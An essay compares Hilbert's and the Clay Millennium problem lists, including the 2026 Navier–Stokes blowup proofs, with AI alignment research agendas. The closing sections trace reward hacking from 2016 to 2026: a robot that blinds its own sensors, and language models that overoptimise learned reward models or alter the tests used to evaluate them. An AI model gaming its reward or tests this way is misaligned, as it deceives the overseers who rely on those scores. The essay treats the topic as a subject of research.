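# How lists of AI alignment problems differ from lists of mathematical problems

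## What the two kinds of list are

A problem list is a published set of open questions meant to direct other people's research. The most famous is David Hilbert's list of 23 mathematical problems, published in 1900. People who write such lists in other fields still tend to cite it as their model. Since 2014, researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers, users or society intend) have published many lists.

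Both kinds of list contain named questions, some motivation, and pointers to earlier work. The main difference is that a mathematical problem usually calls for a proof or a counterexample, while an alignment problem more often calls for a method that works on real machines, and sometimes for a better statement of the problem itself. There are many exceptions. Several of Hilbert's problems were too vague for any single proof to settle, and some alignment problems have answers that anyone can check.

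### Hilbert's address of 1900

Hilbert spoke in Paris on 8 August 1900, at the second International Congress of Mathematicians. According to Grattan-Guinness's *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* (2000), he seems to have written the text too late for the lecture to appear in the congress programme, and he gave it in the section on bibliography and history rather than as a plenary. He had time to present only ten problems. The Göttingen Academy of Sciences printed all 23 soon afterwards, and an English translation followed in 1902. About 250 people came to the congress, although 1,000 had been expected, according to the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert's 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026), and one of them, Charlotte Angas Scott, reported only a "desultory" discussion after the talk.

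The list became famous over the following decades partly because of Hilbert's standing. He was 38 and already among the most respected mathematicians of his generation, and his department at Göttingen led the world. A well-drafted list from an unknown author might have attracted little attention. The historian Jeremy Gray told the Simons Foundation that the place and the person mattered as well as the problems.

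In the preamble of *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert (1900) set out general tests for a good problem. He first cautioned that judging a problem's value in advance is "difficult and often impossible", since the value depends on what the science later gains from it. He then asked for clarity, quoting an old French mathematician who held that a theory is incomplete until its author can explain it to the first man he meets on the street. Hilbert demanded this even more of a problem than of a theory. He also wanted a problem to be hard enough to attract people without being out of reach, and to serve as a guide post, so that work on it leads somewhere beyond it.

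Hilbert's example of a guide post was Fermat's claim that $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. He called this a very special and "apparently unimportant" problem, yet it shows that a problem can be useful long before anyone solves it. While trying to prove the claim, Ernst Kummer introduced ideal numbers, which later became central to number theory. No one proved Fermat right until well over a century after Kummer's work.

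Hilbert separately required that a solution's correctness be established in a finite number of steps from a finite number of hypotheses, all stated exactly in the problem. Alignment researchers can seldom meet this condition because their questions concern machines working among people, and nobody can write out every relevant circumstance in advance.

When a problem resists solution, Hilbert advised looking for a more general standpoint from which it appears as one link in a chain of related problems. He thought specialisation, the opposite move, was even more important. In his view, we often fail at a problem because we haven't yet solved simpler ones, and "all depends" on finding these and solving them with concepts that can be generalised. Otherwise, their solutions won't help with the harder problem.

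Sometimes a problem has no solution as posed, and the task is then to prove that. Mathematicians settled the problems of squaring the circle and solving fifth-degree equations by radicals this way, and Hilbert counted these proofs as full solutions, though in a different sense from the one originally intended. He also gave an example from physics. After failing to build a perpetual motion machine, people asked what laws must hold if such a machine is impossible, which led them to the conservation of energy.

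Such cases convinced Hilbert that every definite mathematical problem can be settled exactly, either by an answer or by a proof that no answer of the desired kind exists. He declared that there is no *ignorabimus* (Latin for "we shall not know") in mathematics, though he conceded that nobody had proved this. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms that supports basic arithmetic, and that a machine could list, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Hilbert's own first problem, on the sizes of infinite sets, turned out to be undecidable from the usual axioms of set theory. His confidence was too strong as a general claim, but mathematicians still count an impossibility proof as a success, as he did.

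Hilbert's problems varied in how precisely he stated them. The third, about two tetrahedra of equal base and height, was so definite that Max Dehn solved it almost at once. The sixth was to treat the axioms of physics mathematically, and the 23rd was to develop the methods of the calculus of variations further. Grattan-Guinness complains that Hilbert never separated problems from research programmes, and wonders why he singled out one branch of mathematics for "further development". Gray defends the loose entries as deliberately vague, because they left later mathematicians room to find the right question. Both can be right about different entries, and mathematicians still disagree about how many of the 23 they have resolved.

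### The Millennium Prize Problems and other imitations

In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private American foundation, announced seven problems with a prize of $1 million for each. They are:

- the Riemann hypothesis, on how far the prime numbers stray from their average distribution;
- P versus NP, on whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve;
- the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions;
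- the Poincaré conjecture, on what distinguishes the three-dimensional sphere from other shapes;
- the Yang–Mills problem, on the mathematical footing of quantum physics;
- the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, on the solutions of certain cubic equations;
- the Hodge conjecture, on the shapes that algebraic equations describe.

The Millennium Prize Problems had a different aim from Hilbert's. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*, the selectors wanted to record some of the hardest questions of the day and make the public aware of them, rather than define new challenges. Three of the seven problems now have answers. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, and in 2026 mathematicians and AI systems settled Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the Riemann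 announcement as a moment of "enormous historic significance".

The selection was less orderly than the resulting list. In *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics*, Jaffe recalls that the first plan was to collect 50 problems by open call, but the institute dropped it after Andrew Wiles warned of "mathematical politics". Four advisers then submitted personal lists and argued by telephone. They preferred the simplest form of each question where that seemed sensible, asked outside experts whether P versus NP deserved a place, and had one or two experts write a precise statement of each problem. The advisers noticed only in November 1999, with the selection under way, that a Paris announcement in 2000 would come a century after Hilbert's. Jaffe acknowledges that personal taste influenced the choices and that another board would have produced a different list.

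Others have set out to imitate Hilbert from the start. Moral philosophers have drafted two short lists for ethics, one practical (which careers and which charities do the most good) and one theoretical (how to value future people, how to act under moral uncertainty). The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *23 Mathematical Challenges* (2021) has the same number of problems as Hilbert's list. The institute wrote to 23 researchers, held a one-day symposium and cut more than 100 suggestions down to 23, which it offered to ARIA, the British government's new agency for research and invention. It deliberately mixed problems that have a definite answer, such as the Riemann hypothesis, with loosely posed ones, such as a theory of free will. Like Hilbert, who wanted a problem to serve as a guide post, it also favoured problems whose investigation would be fruitful even without a solution.

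### What alignment means

Developers train a modern AI system rather than programming it rule by rule. They choose an objective, usually a numerical score, and a training process adjusts the system until it scores well. But a system can score well without doing what its developers wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess. The robot can do well by cleaning, but it can do equally well by switching off its cameras or covering the mess with something it cannot see through. The core of alignment is getting a system to do what people meant, including in situations they did not foresee.

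Researchers agree less about whose wishes count. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) ask how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and suggest in a footnote that "the interests of sentient beings" might be a more careful wording than human interests. A system that helped its user commit fraud would meet the first definition and fail the second. Two lists of alignment problems can therefore serve different goals, which has no real counterpart in lists of conjectures.

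### Alignment lists up to 2024

Calls for a list of AI alignment problems came before the lists themselves. An early post, *Open Problems*, cites Hilbert and the Clay prizes and complains that even people able to work on "Friendly AI", an older name for much the same goal, often did not clearly know what the open problems were. Its author wanted someone to define each problem fairly precisely, explain how the problems interact, point to existing research and suggest directions. A commenter objected that the Manhattan Project would never have published the questions whose answers would let someone build a bomb. The author replied that the aim was to publish only problem definitions that reduce the danger. Hilbert had no such worry, but it persists in AI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, says of its own wider agenda that it cannot publish all its research objectives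 because the work is sensitive.

In December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, released the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, along with six supporting papers. It covers six topics, from decision theory to the learning of human values. Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that met four conditions: progress was possible immediately, few others were working on the topic, the results would help with aligned systems in particular rather than AI in general, and the work could not safely be handed over to AI systems. They expected smarter-than-human AI to be perhaps decades away and wanted the theory ready before it arrived.

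One of their entries is very different from a Clay problem. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff had turned prediction into a formal problem. An agent receives one bit at a time from an environment, which may be any computable process, and has to predict the next bit. Its score depends on its predictions, with simpler environments carrying more weight. This agent stands outside its environment, whereas a real machine is part of the world it predicts. Soares and Fallenstein therefore ask what, formally, the induction problem is for an agent inside its environment, which environments belong in the set, what replaces the weighting by simplicity and how to score the agent. The open problem is to produce a finished statement like the one from which work on Hilbert's third problem could start. MIRI added a second agenda in 2016, with eight research areas on systems that learn, and planned to divide its time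 about equally between the two.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared the same year, from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought talk of superintelligence had made the subject needlessly speculative and wanted problems "ready for experimentation today". They sorted their five problems by where the design goes wrong:

- The designers may write down the wrong objective, which leads to harmful side effects or to reward hacking (a high score without the intended result).
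- They may have the right objective but be unable to afford to check it often, which is the problem of scalable oversight.
- They may have the right objective and still get bad behaviour from the learning process, through dangerous exploration or through conditions that differ from those in training.

"Concrete" here means that a problem can be studied by experiment, even if it has not yet been stated exactly. For example, one way to limit a robot's side effects is to penalise it for changing its surroundings, using some distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state $s_i$ and the initial state $s_0$. Amodei and colleagues point out that such a robot would also resist changes that come from other people or from the natural course of events. One can instead compare the robot's future with the future under a passive policy, $\pi_{null}$, in which it does nothing. That fixes the first problem,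 but suddenly doing nothing may not be passive at all if the robot is holding a heavy box. The measure also depends on how one describes the state, since a spinning fan can be described as constantly changing or as constant. Anyone who takes up the problem has to decide what "change to the environment" means before trying to reduce it.

Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) offered a roadmap for the wider field of machine learning in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, with four areas and a one-line goal for each. Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual events, monitoring means detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour, alignment means building models that represent and safely optimise human values, and systemic safety means using machine learning against broader risks such as cyberattacks. Alignment is one part of safety in this list, though many later authors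 use the word more broadly. The paper argues for starting early partly by citing a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development.

Hendrycks and colleagues also qualify Hilbert's advice about easier problems. Much research on attacks against image classifiers had studied an adversary who may change the input only by a small amount on a fixed mathematical measure. This simplification drove progress, but a real attacker can rotate a copyrighted image to get it past a filter, and a malicious program need not look like any harmless one as long as the detector misses it. Hendrycks and colleagues encourage researchers not to rely too heavily on any one simplification. Concepts developed that way may not meet Hilbert's condition that they generalise.

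Neel Nanda wrote *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) mainly for people new to the field, which tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks to find out how they work. He graded the problems by difficulty. An A problem should take a trained beginner a few days to two weeks, a B problem several weeks or more, and a C problem might fill an internship of two or three months. A D problem was an exciting but rough idea. Nanda also marked his favourites and said that the marks reflected his own taste.

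Many of the 200 problems fit Hilbert's advice closely, whether or not Nanda had it in mind. One is to find the algorithm that a tiny network uses to add five-digit numbers. It has a clear right answer, so it is good for practice and for testing techniques, though Nanda grants that such problems are less useful than work on real language models. By July 2024 he was calling the whole sequence "fairly out of date".

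The largest list of this period, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024), concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It contains 18 challenges, with more than 200 research questions under them. Its three categories are scientific understanding of the models, methods for developing and deploying them, and sociotechnical challenges. The third category includes questions about society that changes to a model alone could not answer.

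### Lists from 2025 onwards

More recent lists often come from funders, or from researchers writing for them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025) combines the views of about 30 researchers from 18 organisations. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled them on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, and according to a note on the paper, the result does not necessarily reflect the opinion of any one author. Readers get more breadth from such a list than from Hilbert's or Nanda's, but less of one informed person's judgement about what matters most.

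UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, a series of posts from 2025, lists the research areas that a fund of more than £15 million is meant to support. The Alignment Project's backers include the British and Canadian AI safety bodies, Amazon Web Services and the AI developer Anthropic. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* frames the project's two goals as questions about how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

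The authors chose areas that they think the AI safety community underrates, so applicants should not read the agenda as a ranking of importance. The authors also say that its coverage is uneven. Many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and the authors hope to cover other areas in as much detail in later versions. They invite proposals on questions outside the list and refer readers to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Another list from the same year, the Singapore Consensus, came out of an international meeting of researchers.

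UK AISI's own alignment team has a separate agenda, which includes a list of open problems that the team has promised to keep updated. The team organises its research around safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case needs a theory of why a method works, experiments that support the theory, and engineering that makes the method efficient enough to use, and each part shapes the others. The team says a theoretical protocol for overseeing AI systems is of little use if nobody can find an efficient way to run it. By contrast, a proof of the Hodge conjecture would be complete regardless of progress on the other six Clay problems.

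### The steps in making a list

Anyone who draws up a list in either field faces much the same decisions. They must word each problem so that its solution would answer the question they meant, and in AI the wording may need revision as the systems change. Someone must decide what would count as a solution, and someone must check claimed solutions. A funder will also want dates and an order of work. If the goal is as large as alignment, the list-maker must divide it into problems that separate teams can take on and decide which of them to make formal enough for a proof.

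## Wording a problem so that its solution answers the question meant

Some of Hilbert's problems have a fixed statement and lack only an answer, but others plainly do not. A list-maker who takes mathematics as a model may overlook this difference. Even a fixed statement can differ from the question mathematicians cared about, as they found with the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026.

### Hilbert's problems after 126 years

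The Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable*, a review from June 2026, gives each of the 23 problems a status.

| Status | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 18, 21 | 7 |
| Resolved for some cases | 5, 6, 11, 13, 22 | 5 |
| "It's complicated" | 1, 2, 9, 15, 19, 20, 23 | 7 |
| Too vague | 4 | 1 |
| Unresolved | 8, 12, 16 | 3 |

The review came out five months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known part of problem 8. Hilbert put other questions about prime numbers in the same entry, so problem 8 now fits best under "resolved for some cases". That leaves problems 12 and 16 unresolved.

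Fewer than a third of Hilbert's problems are listed simply as resolved. Some of the rest are very hard, but in several cases the difficulty is in how the question was posed. Problem 2 was to prove that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. Gödel proved that the usual axioms cannot establish their own consistency, and mathematicians accept the theorem but still debate whether it settles what Hilbert asked. Problem 15 was to make a set of counting methods in geometry rigorous, and there is no consensus on whether work from 2020 fully does so.

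Hilbert's Problem 4 concerns geometries in which a straight line is still the shortest path between two points but other familiar rules fail. Mathematicians now consider it too vague to have a clear resolution, though it has prompted much research. Problem 6, on the axioms of physics, has no natural end. Mathematicians have dealt with one branch at a time, from classical mechanics in 1903 to fluid dynamics in 2025, and the Simons Foundation expects the work to continue more or less forever. Problem 23, the further development of the calculus of variations, has no defined goal, so nobody could have offered a prize for solving it. Hilbert said he included it because he thought people undervalued recent advances in the subject. The entry did well by that measure, since he and others made rapid progress over the next few decades.

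Problem 12, which concerns extending a theorem of Kronecker's to more general number systems, had a different fault. Hilbert made some mistakes in stating it. According to the Simons Foundation, these probably delayed progress, although the problem also gave rise to class field theory, now a branch of algebraic number theory.

Mathematicians disagree about what Hilbert meant to ask in problem 13. He asked whether one can solve every seventh-degree equation using functions of at most two variables, and the answer depends on which functions one allows. In 1957 Vladimir Arnold and Andrey Kolmogorov settled the question for continuous functions, a very broad class. Mathematicians recently noticed hints in Arnold's work that the two men thought Hilbert's true aim was more general, and research on the problem has resumed, decades after their correct and celebrated solution.

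### The official Navier–Stokes statement

The Clay prize problems leave less to interpretation, because the Clay Mathematics Institute judges proposed solutions against the official statement of each problem. Charles Fefferman wrote the one for Navier–Stokes in 2000. The current copy, Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), starts from the equations of motion for an incompressible fluid:

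$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here $u(x,t)$ is the fluid's velocity at point $x$ and time $t$, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ is the viscosity (a positive constant), and $f$ is an outside force such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid: the left side is the parcel's acceleration, and the right side adds up friction within the fluid, differences in pressure and the outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

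The fluid starts with a smooth velocity $u^\circ(x)$, meaning one that can be differentiated any number of times. In open space, both the starting velocity and the force must fade rapidly at large distances. Fefferman accepts a solution as physically reasonable only if the velocity $u$ and pressure $p$ stay smooth for all time and the total kinetic energy stays below some fixed bound. The speed at some point might instead grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Proving any one of four statements solves the problem.

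| Option | Setting | Outside force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open space | None | Every smooth start has a reasonable solution for all time |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | The same as A |
| C | Open space | Solver may choose one | Some smooth start and smooth force have no reasonable solution |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Solver may choose one | The same as C |

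Fefferman offers the four options "to give reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem", and his treatment of the force fits that purpose. Someone trying to prove A must handle every possible starting flow but not every possible force, which makes the task easier. Someone trying to prove C needs only one example, which is easier to find when they can choose the force.

Each choice helps the solver, but together they mean that a proof of C does not disprove A, and a proof of D does not disprove B. If A is false, some starting flow breaks down with no force, which proves C because zero is an allowed force. At least one of A and C must therefore be true. But both could be true, because a fluid might stay smooth forever when left to itself and still blow up under some carefully chosen force.

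The official text has needed corrections too. It required the velocity to be the same in every copy of the repeating box, and an erratum adds that the pressure must be as well. Without this condition, a pressure that rose steadily in one direction could push the whole fluid along as an outside force would, and B is supposed to exclude outside forces.

People also differed over what the problem was for. An old Clay Mathematics Institute page, *Navier-Stokes Equations*, gives the challenge as "substantial progress toward a mathematical theory" of the equations, which is closer in style to Hilbert's 23rd problem than to Fefferman's text. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: solutions always stay smooth, they can become singular but still have only one possible future, or they can become singular and then continue in more than one way. The official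 problem separates the first possibility from the other two. The same text associates the mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya with another view, that the important distinction is whether a solution has only one possible future.

### A blowup that needs its force

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C that also proves D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company gave options A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached its result about 88 hours after the first agents started. The main theorem of the resulting paper, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is that for every viscosity there is a smooth force that takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed by time $t=1$, while the kinetic energy stays bounded. The force acts only in a limited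 region of space and time.

It is easy to find some force that fits a given flow. One can pick any incompressible flow $u$ and pressure $p$, and define $f$ as whatever is left over:

$$f = \frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u - \nu\Delta u + \nabla p.$$

The equation then holds automatically. The difficulty is to pick a flow that blows up while this remainder stays smooth. The separate terms become infinite at the singularity, so they have to cancel precisely.

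OpenAI's flow is a vortex that shrinks as it speeds up. Let $\tau = 1-t$ be the time left before the singularity, and let $h$ be a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The core of the vortex has a radius of order $\tau^{1/2}$ and a length of order $\tau^{1/2-h}$, so it gets thinner faster than it gets shorter. Its highest speeds are of order $\tau^{-1/2-h}$, which tends to infinity. Its volume is of order $\tau^{3/2-h}$, and multiplying that by the square of the speed gives an energy of order

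$$\tau^{3/2-h}\cdot\tau^{-1-2h} = \tau^{1/2-3h},$$

which tends to zero. The speed can therefore become infinite without infinite energy.

The vortex joins calmer fluid in a ring-shaped region around the core. For the vortex alone, the leftover force there would become infinite, so the construction adds a series of small, rapidly varying pulses. An exponentially weak outside force starts each pulse, and the shear in the surrounding flow makes the pulse grow. The momentum the pulses carry cancels the infinite part of the leftover force. Lei and Ren (2026) have since given a simpler, self-contained version of the argument in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*.

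Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled". In *Scientific American*, Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* called the force a loophole and quoted Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who agreed that the Clay problem was settled but thought that the main problem about the equations was still open. Most other research groups had been looking for a breakdown that comes from the fluid's own motion. Diego Córdoba, who had developed the strategy of building special forces with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defended including a force on the grounds that every fluid we know of is subject to one. This is a fair reply to the objection that forces in general are unphysical, but a weaker defence of this force, which is far more elaborate than gravity.

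"Loophole" is also a little unfair to the solver, because the agents answered a question that Fefferman had asked. C and D were in his official text for anyone to attempt, and OpenAI deliberately assigned them.

Could one get an unforced blowup from OpenAI's construction by removing the force? It won't work from the very beginning, because the fluid starts at rest. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) has a short argument for this. With no force, or with a force that pressure can balance exactly, the energy equation for a fluid starting from rest is

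$$\frac12\int |u(x,t)|^2\,dx + \nu\int_0^t\!\!\int |\nabla u|^2\,dx\,ds = 0.$$

Neither term can be negative, so both are zero and the fluid never moves. One might still hope to set the fluid moving with the force, then switch the force off shortly before the singularity.

In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved that this fails as well. They assumed, as in OpenAI's flow, that the core is exactly symmetric about its axis and that the flow's average around the axis obeys particular limits on how fast it grows. They also assumed that the force is analytic in space, a stronger condition than smoothness. An analytic function's values in any small region determine it everywhere nearby, whereas a smooth function can be exactly zero in one place and start to rise in another. A force of zero is analytic,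 so the assumption covers the unforced case.

With an analytic force, the velocity is also analytic at every moment before the possible singularity. The flow and a rotated copy of it agree inside the symmetric core, so their difference is zero there. An analytic function that is zero in a small ball is zero throughout the surrounding region, so the whole flow near the singular point must be symmetric and cannot contain the pulses. Constantin and colleagues show that the speed of a symmetric flow within those growth limits stays bounded. The force in OpenAI's construction therefore can neither vanish near the singular point nor be analytic there.

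Silvestre told Howlett that this essentially proves that the forced formulation differed from the problem people wanted to solve. That is right about the method, but the theorem covers only flows with those two features. It left open whether an unforced fluid could blow up in some other way.

On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge published a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that blowup can occur with no outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes their strategy. They numerically built an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the result covers both open space and the repeating box. Options A and B are therefore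 false, and C and D hold even with $f=0$. The official problem and the unforced one have the same answer, but showing this required a different proof.

Even this does not serve every purpose people had in mind. Terence Tao, a mathematician who works on these equations, wrote in September that experts already widely expected blowup to be possible both with and without a force. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) calls solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for mathematical understanding. On that view, a proof that few people understand falls short even if it answers exactly the right question. Changing the treatment of $f$ cannot fix that, and there is no official problem statement for understanding fluids.

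### Prize problems that are hard to state formally

Fefferman's four options are precise enough for a mathematician to work from, but a computer needs a more precise statement. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public collection of the seven Clay problems translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A September 2026 review found that its translations of the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem were too incomplete to serve as targets.

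The Hodge conjecture is about geometric shapes that equations define over the complex numbers. The Lean version defined these shapes in a way that left them with no complex points, so its statement of the conjecture was vacuously true. Repairing the definition would have exposed another defect, which made the statement false. A faithful version needs several definitions that Lean's main mathematical library doesn't yet contain. The Yang–Mills translation didn't connect the quantum theory to Yang–Mills theory or to relativity, and a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy the part about existence.

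The easier problems also had faults. A mistake in the P versus NP file placed every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For Navier–Stokes, the collection at one stage included the combined statement "A, B, C or D" as a single target. Since A and C cannot both be false, anyone could prove this statement using logic and a simple rescaling of the equations, without any fluid dynamics. The maintainers removed it, then removed it again after it reappeared.

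These errors of translation show how much a problem's meaning can depend on definitions that experts share but rarely write out, though they don't show that the original Hodge conjecture is vague. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, goes further, arguing that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). He also argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The general result concerns arbitrary texts, however, and gives little reason to think that a short statement such as C has two meanings. Two different proofs can also establish the same theorem. For the prize problem, the final Lean theorem has to match Fefferman's option, and both are much shorter than the proofs.

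The maintainers now ask anyone who changes a statement to supply a test showing that the new version is not trivially provable or refutable. People who write other lists could do a similar check without Lean. Before publishing a problem, they can look for the easiest answer that fits the wording and ask whether they would be happy with it. Someone who did this for option C would have thought of an elaborate force with no physical counterpart, and could have ruled it out or said it was welcome.

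### When an alignment problem is badly worded

Three things limited the damage in the Navier–Stokes case. Option C had one meaning, so nobody had to argue about whether a force was allowed. Mathematicians could prove that OpenAI's method did not extend to the unforced question. They could also pose that question again by setting $f$ to zero. Alignment problems have these advantages only sometimes.

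Some problems about AI do have exact wording. One is the problem about image classifiers that Hendrycks and colleagues criticised for drawing too much attention. Given a classifier $F$, an image $x$ and a small limit $\varepsilon$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$F(x+\delta)\neq F(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon.$$

Once everyone agrees on how to measure the size of $\delta$, no one can dispute whether a given change qualifies, so the wording is as definite as Fefferman's. But the question is the wrong one for a copyright filter, because a rotated image differs from the original by far more than $\varepsilon$. An alignment problem can therefore go wrong in ways that more exact wording would not fix.

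More often the wording can be read in more than one way. In Amodei and colleagues' problem of limiting a robot's side effects, two teams that describe the spinning fan differently are working on different problems, even if they write down the same formula, and both could report success. This is more like Hilbert's 13th problem than Navier–Stokes, except that the teams might not notice for some time that they disagree. The competing definitions of alignment create the same difficulty on a larger scale.

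It is often easy to show that a definition of side effects is wrong. One imagined case, the heavy box, is enough to rule out doing nothing as a safe standard. Constantin and colleagues needed a long paper, but they proved something stronger, that a whole family of flows could not answer the unforced question. They could prove this because that question also had an exact form. People's idea of an unwanted side effect consists mostly of many judgements about particular cases, and no one can prove that a new definition agrees with all of them. Researchers can keep looking for counterexamples and place some trust in a definition that survives for a while.

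A list-maker can still use the counterexamples. The entry could include the heavy box and the spinning fan as cases that any proposed measure has to handle sensibly. They would serve roughly the same purpose as the tests in the Lean collection, helping researchers rule out bad measures early without proving that a measure is right.

The difficulty of posing the question again varies more than the other two, and it depends on what people have built in the meantime. Ten weeks separated the forced blowup from the unforced one. The forced theorem remained true and useful throughout, and no engineering depended on option C. Some alignment problems are equally easy to revise. If someone proposes a formal induction problem for an agent inside its environment, as Soares and Fallenstein requested, and the proposal misses the point, others can discard it and lose only the time spent on it.

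Work on image classifiers takes more work to redirect, because researchers have to devise new attacks, defences and tests when the permitted changes go beyond a small $\delta$. The worst case is a faulty definition that a developer has already used to train a system. Correcting the wording on the list will not change that system, which may already have learned to exploit the faulty definition, a behaviour known as reward hacking. Researchers should therefore look for unwelcome answers to such problems before anyone turns the wording into an objective.

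## Keeping a problem current as AI systems change

Even a well-worded alignment problem can go out of date, because developers soon replace the AI systems it is about. The same words may then refer to different systems, much as "the president's health" may refer to a different person's health after an election. Hilbert's third problem doesn't have this difficulty because it is about tetrahedra, which are the same now as they were in 1900.

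Reward hacking is a good case to follow, because researchers have studied it under one name since 2016 in very different kinds of system.

### Reward hacking from 2016 to 2026

When Amodei and colleagues put reward hacking on their list, they mostly had in mind reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. They traced the problem to several causes besides the cleaning robot's limited view of the office. A measure that tracks good work under ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system tries to maximise it. For example, a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain. A capable enough agent could also tamper with the physical device that computes its reward. Google's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), which announced the list, called all five problems "minor issues today".

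In 2016, a solution would have been a way to train agents to pursue the outside goal even when they could fool themselves. Amodei and colleagues suggested testing this with "delusion boxes", which let an agent distort its own perception so that it appears to succeed. They thought a full solution would be very difficult and listed ten partial remedies. One was a trip wire, a deliberate weakness that sets off an alarm when an agent exploits it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) then turned several problems from Amodei and colleagues' list and similar lists into small test environments.

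Another of the ten remedies was to train a fixed reward function in advance, so that the agent could not influence it. Developers later trained language models in much this way. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to score well with the reward model. The language model has no sensor to cover, but the reward model only approximates what people like. If training goes on too long, the language model finds answers that score highly but are worse.

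Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It supplied 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against a smaller model and watched what happened to the gold score. In the simplest method, the language model writes $n$ answers and the smaller reward model picks the best. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score $R$ followed

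$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{init})}.$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures how far the outputs of the optimised model $\pi$ have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{init}$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$. With reinforcement learning the curve was $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then confirmed that it also predicted the results at $n=60{,}000$.

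The question had become how far a developer can safely optimise against a learned reward. A reliable forecast of the point where true performance peaks would have answered it, since the developer could stop there. Amodei and colleagues wanted much more than this, but Gao and colleagues came close to providing such a forecast within their artificial set-up.

Researchers are still working on this version of the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits newer methods that train no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how the amount of preference data affects the results. But the forecast doesn't cover some of the worst cases. As Gao and colleagues warned, a small, well-aimed change to a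 model can alter its behaviour a lot while barely changing $d$. Knowing $d$ is also of little help if a model can alter the test used to evaluate it.

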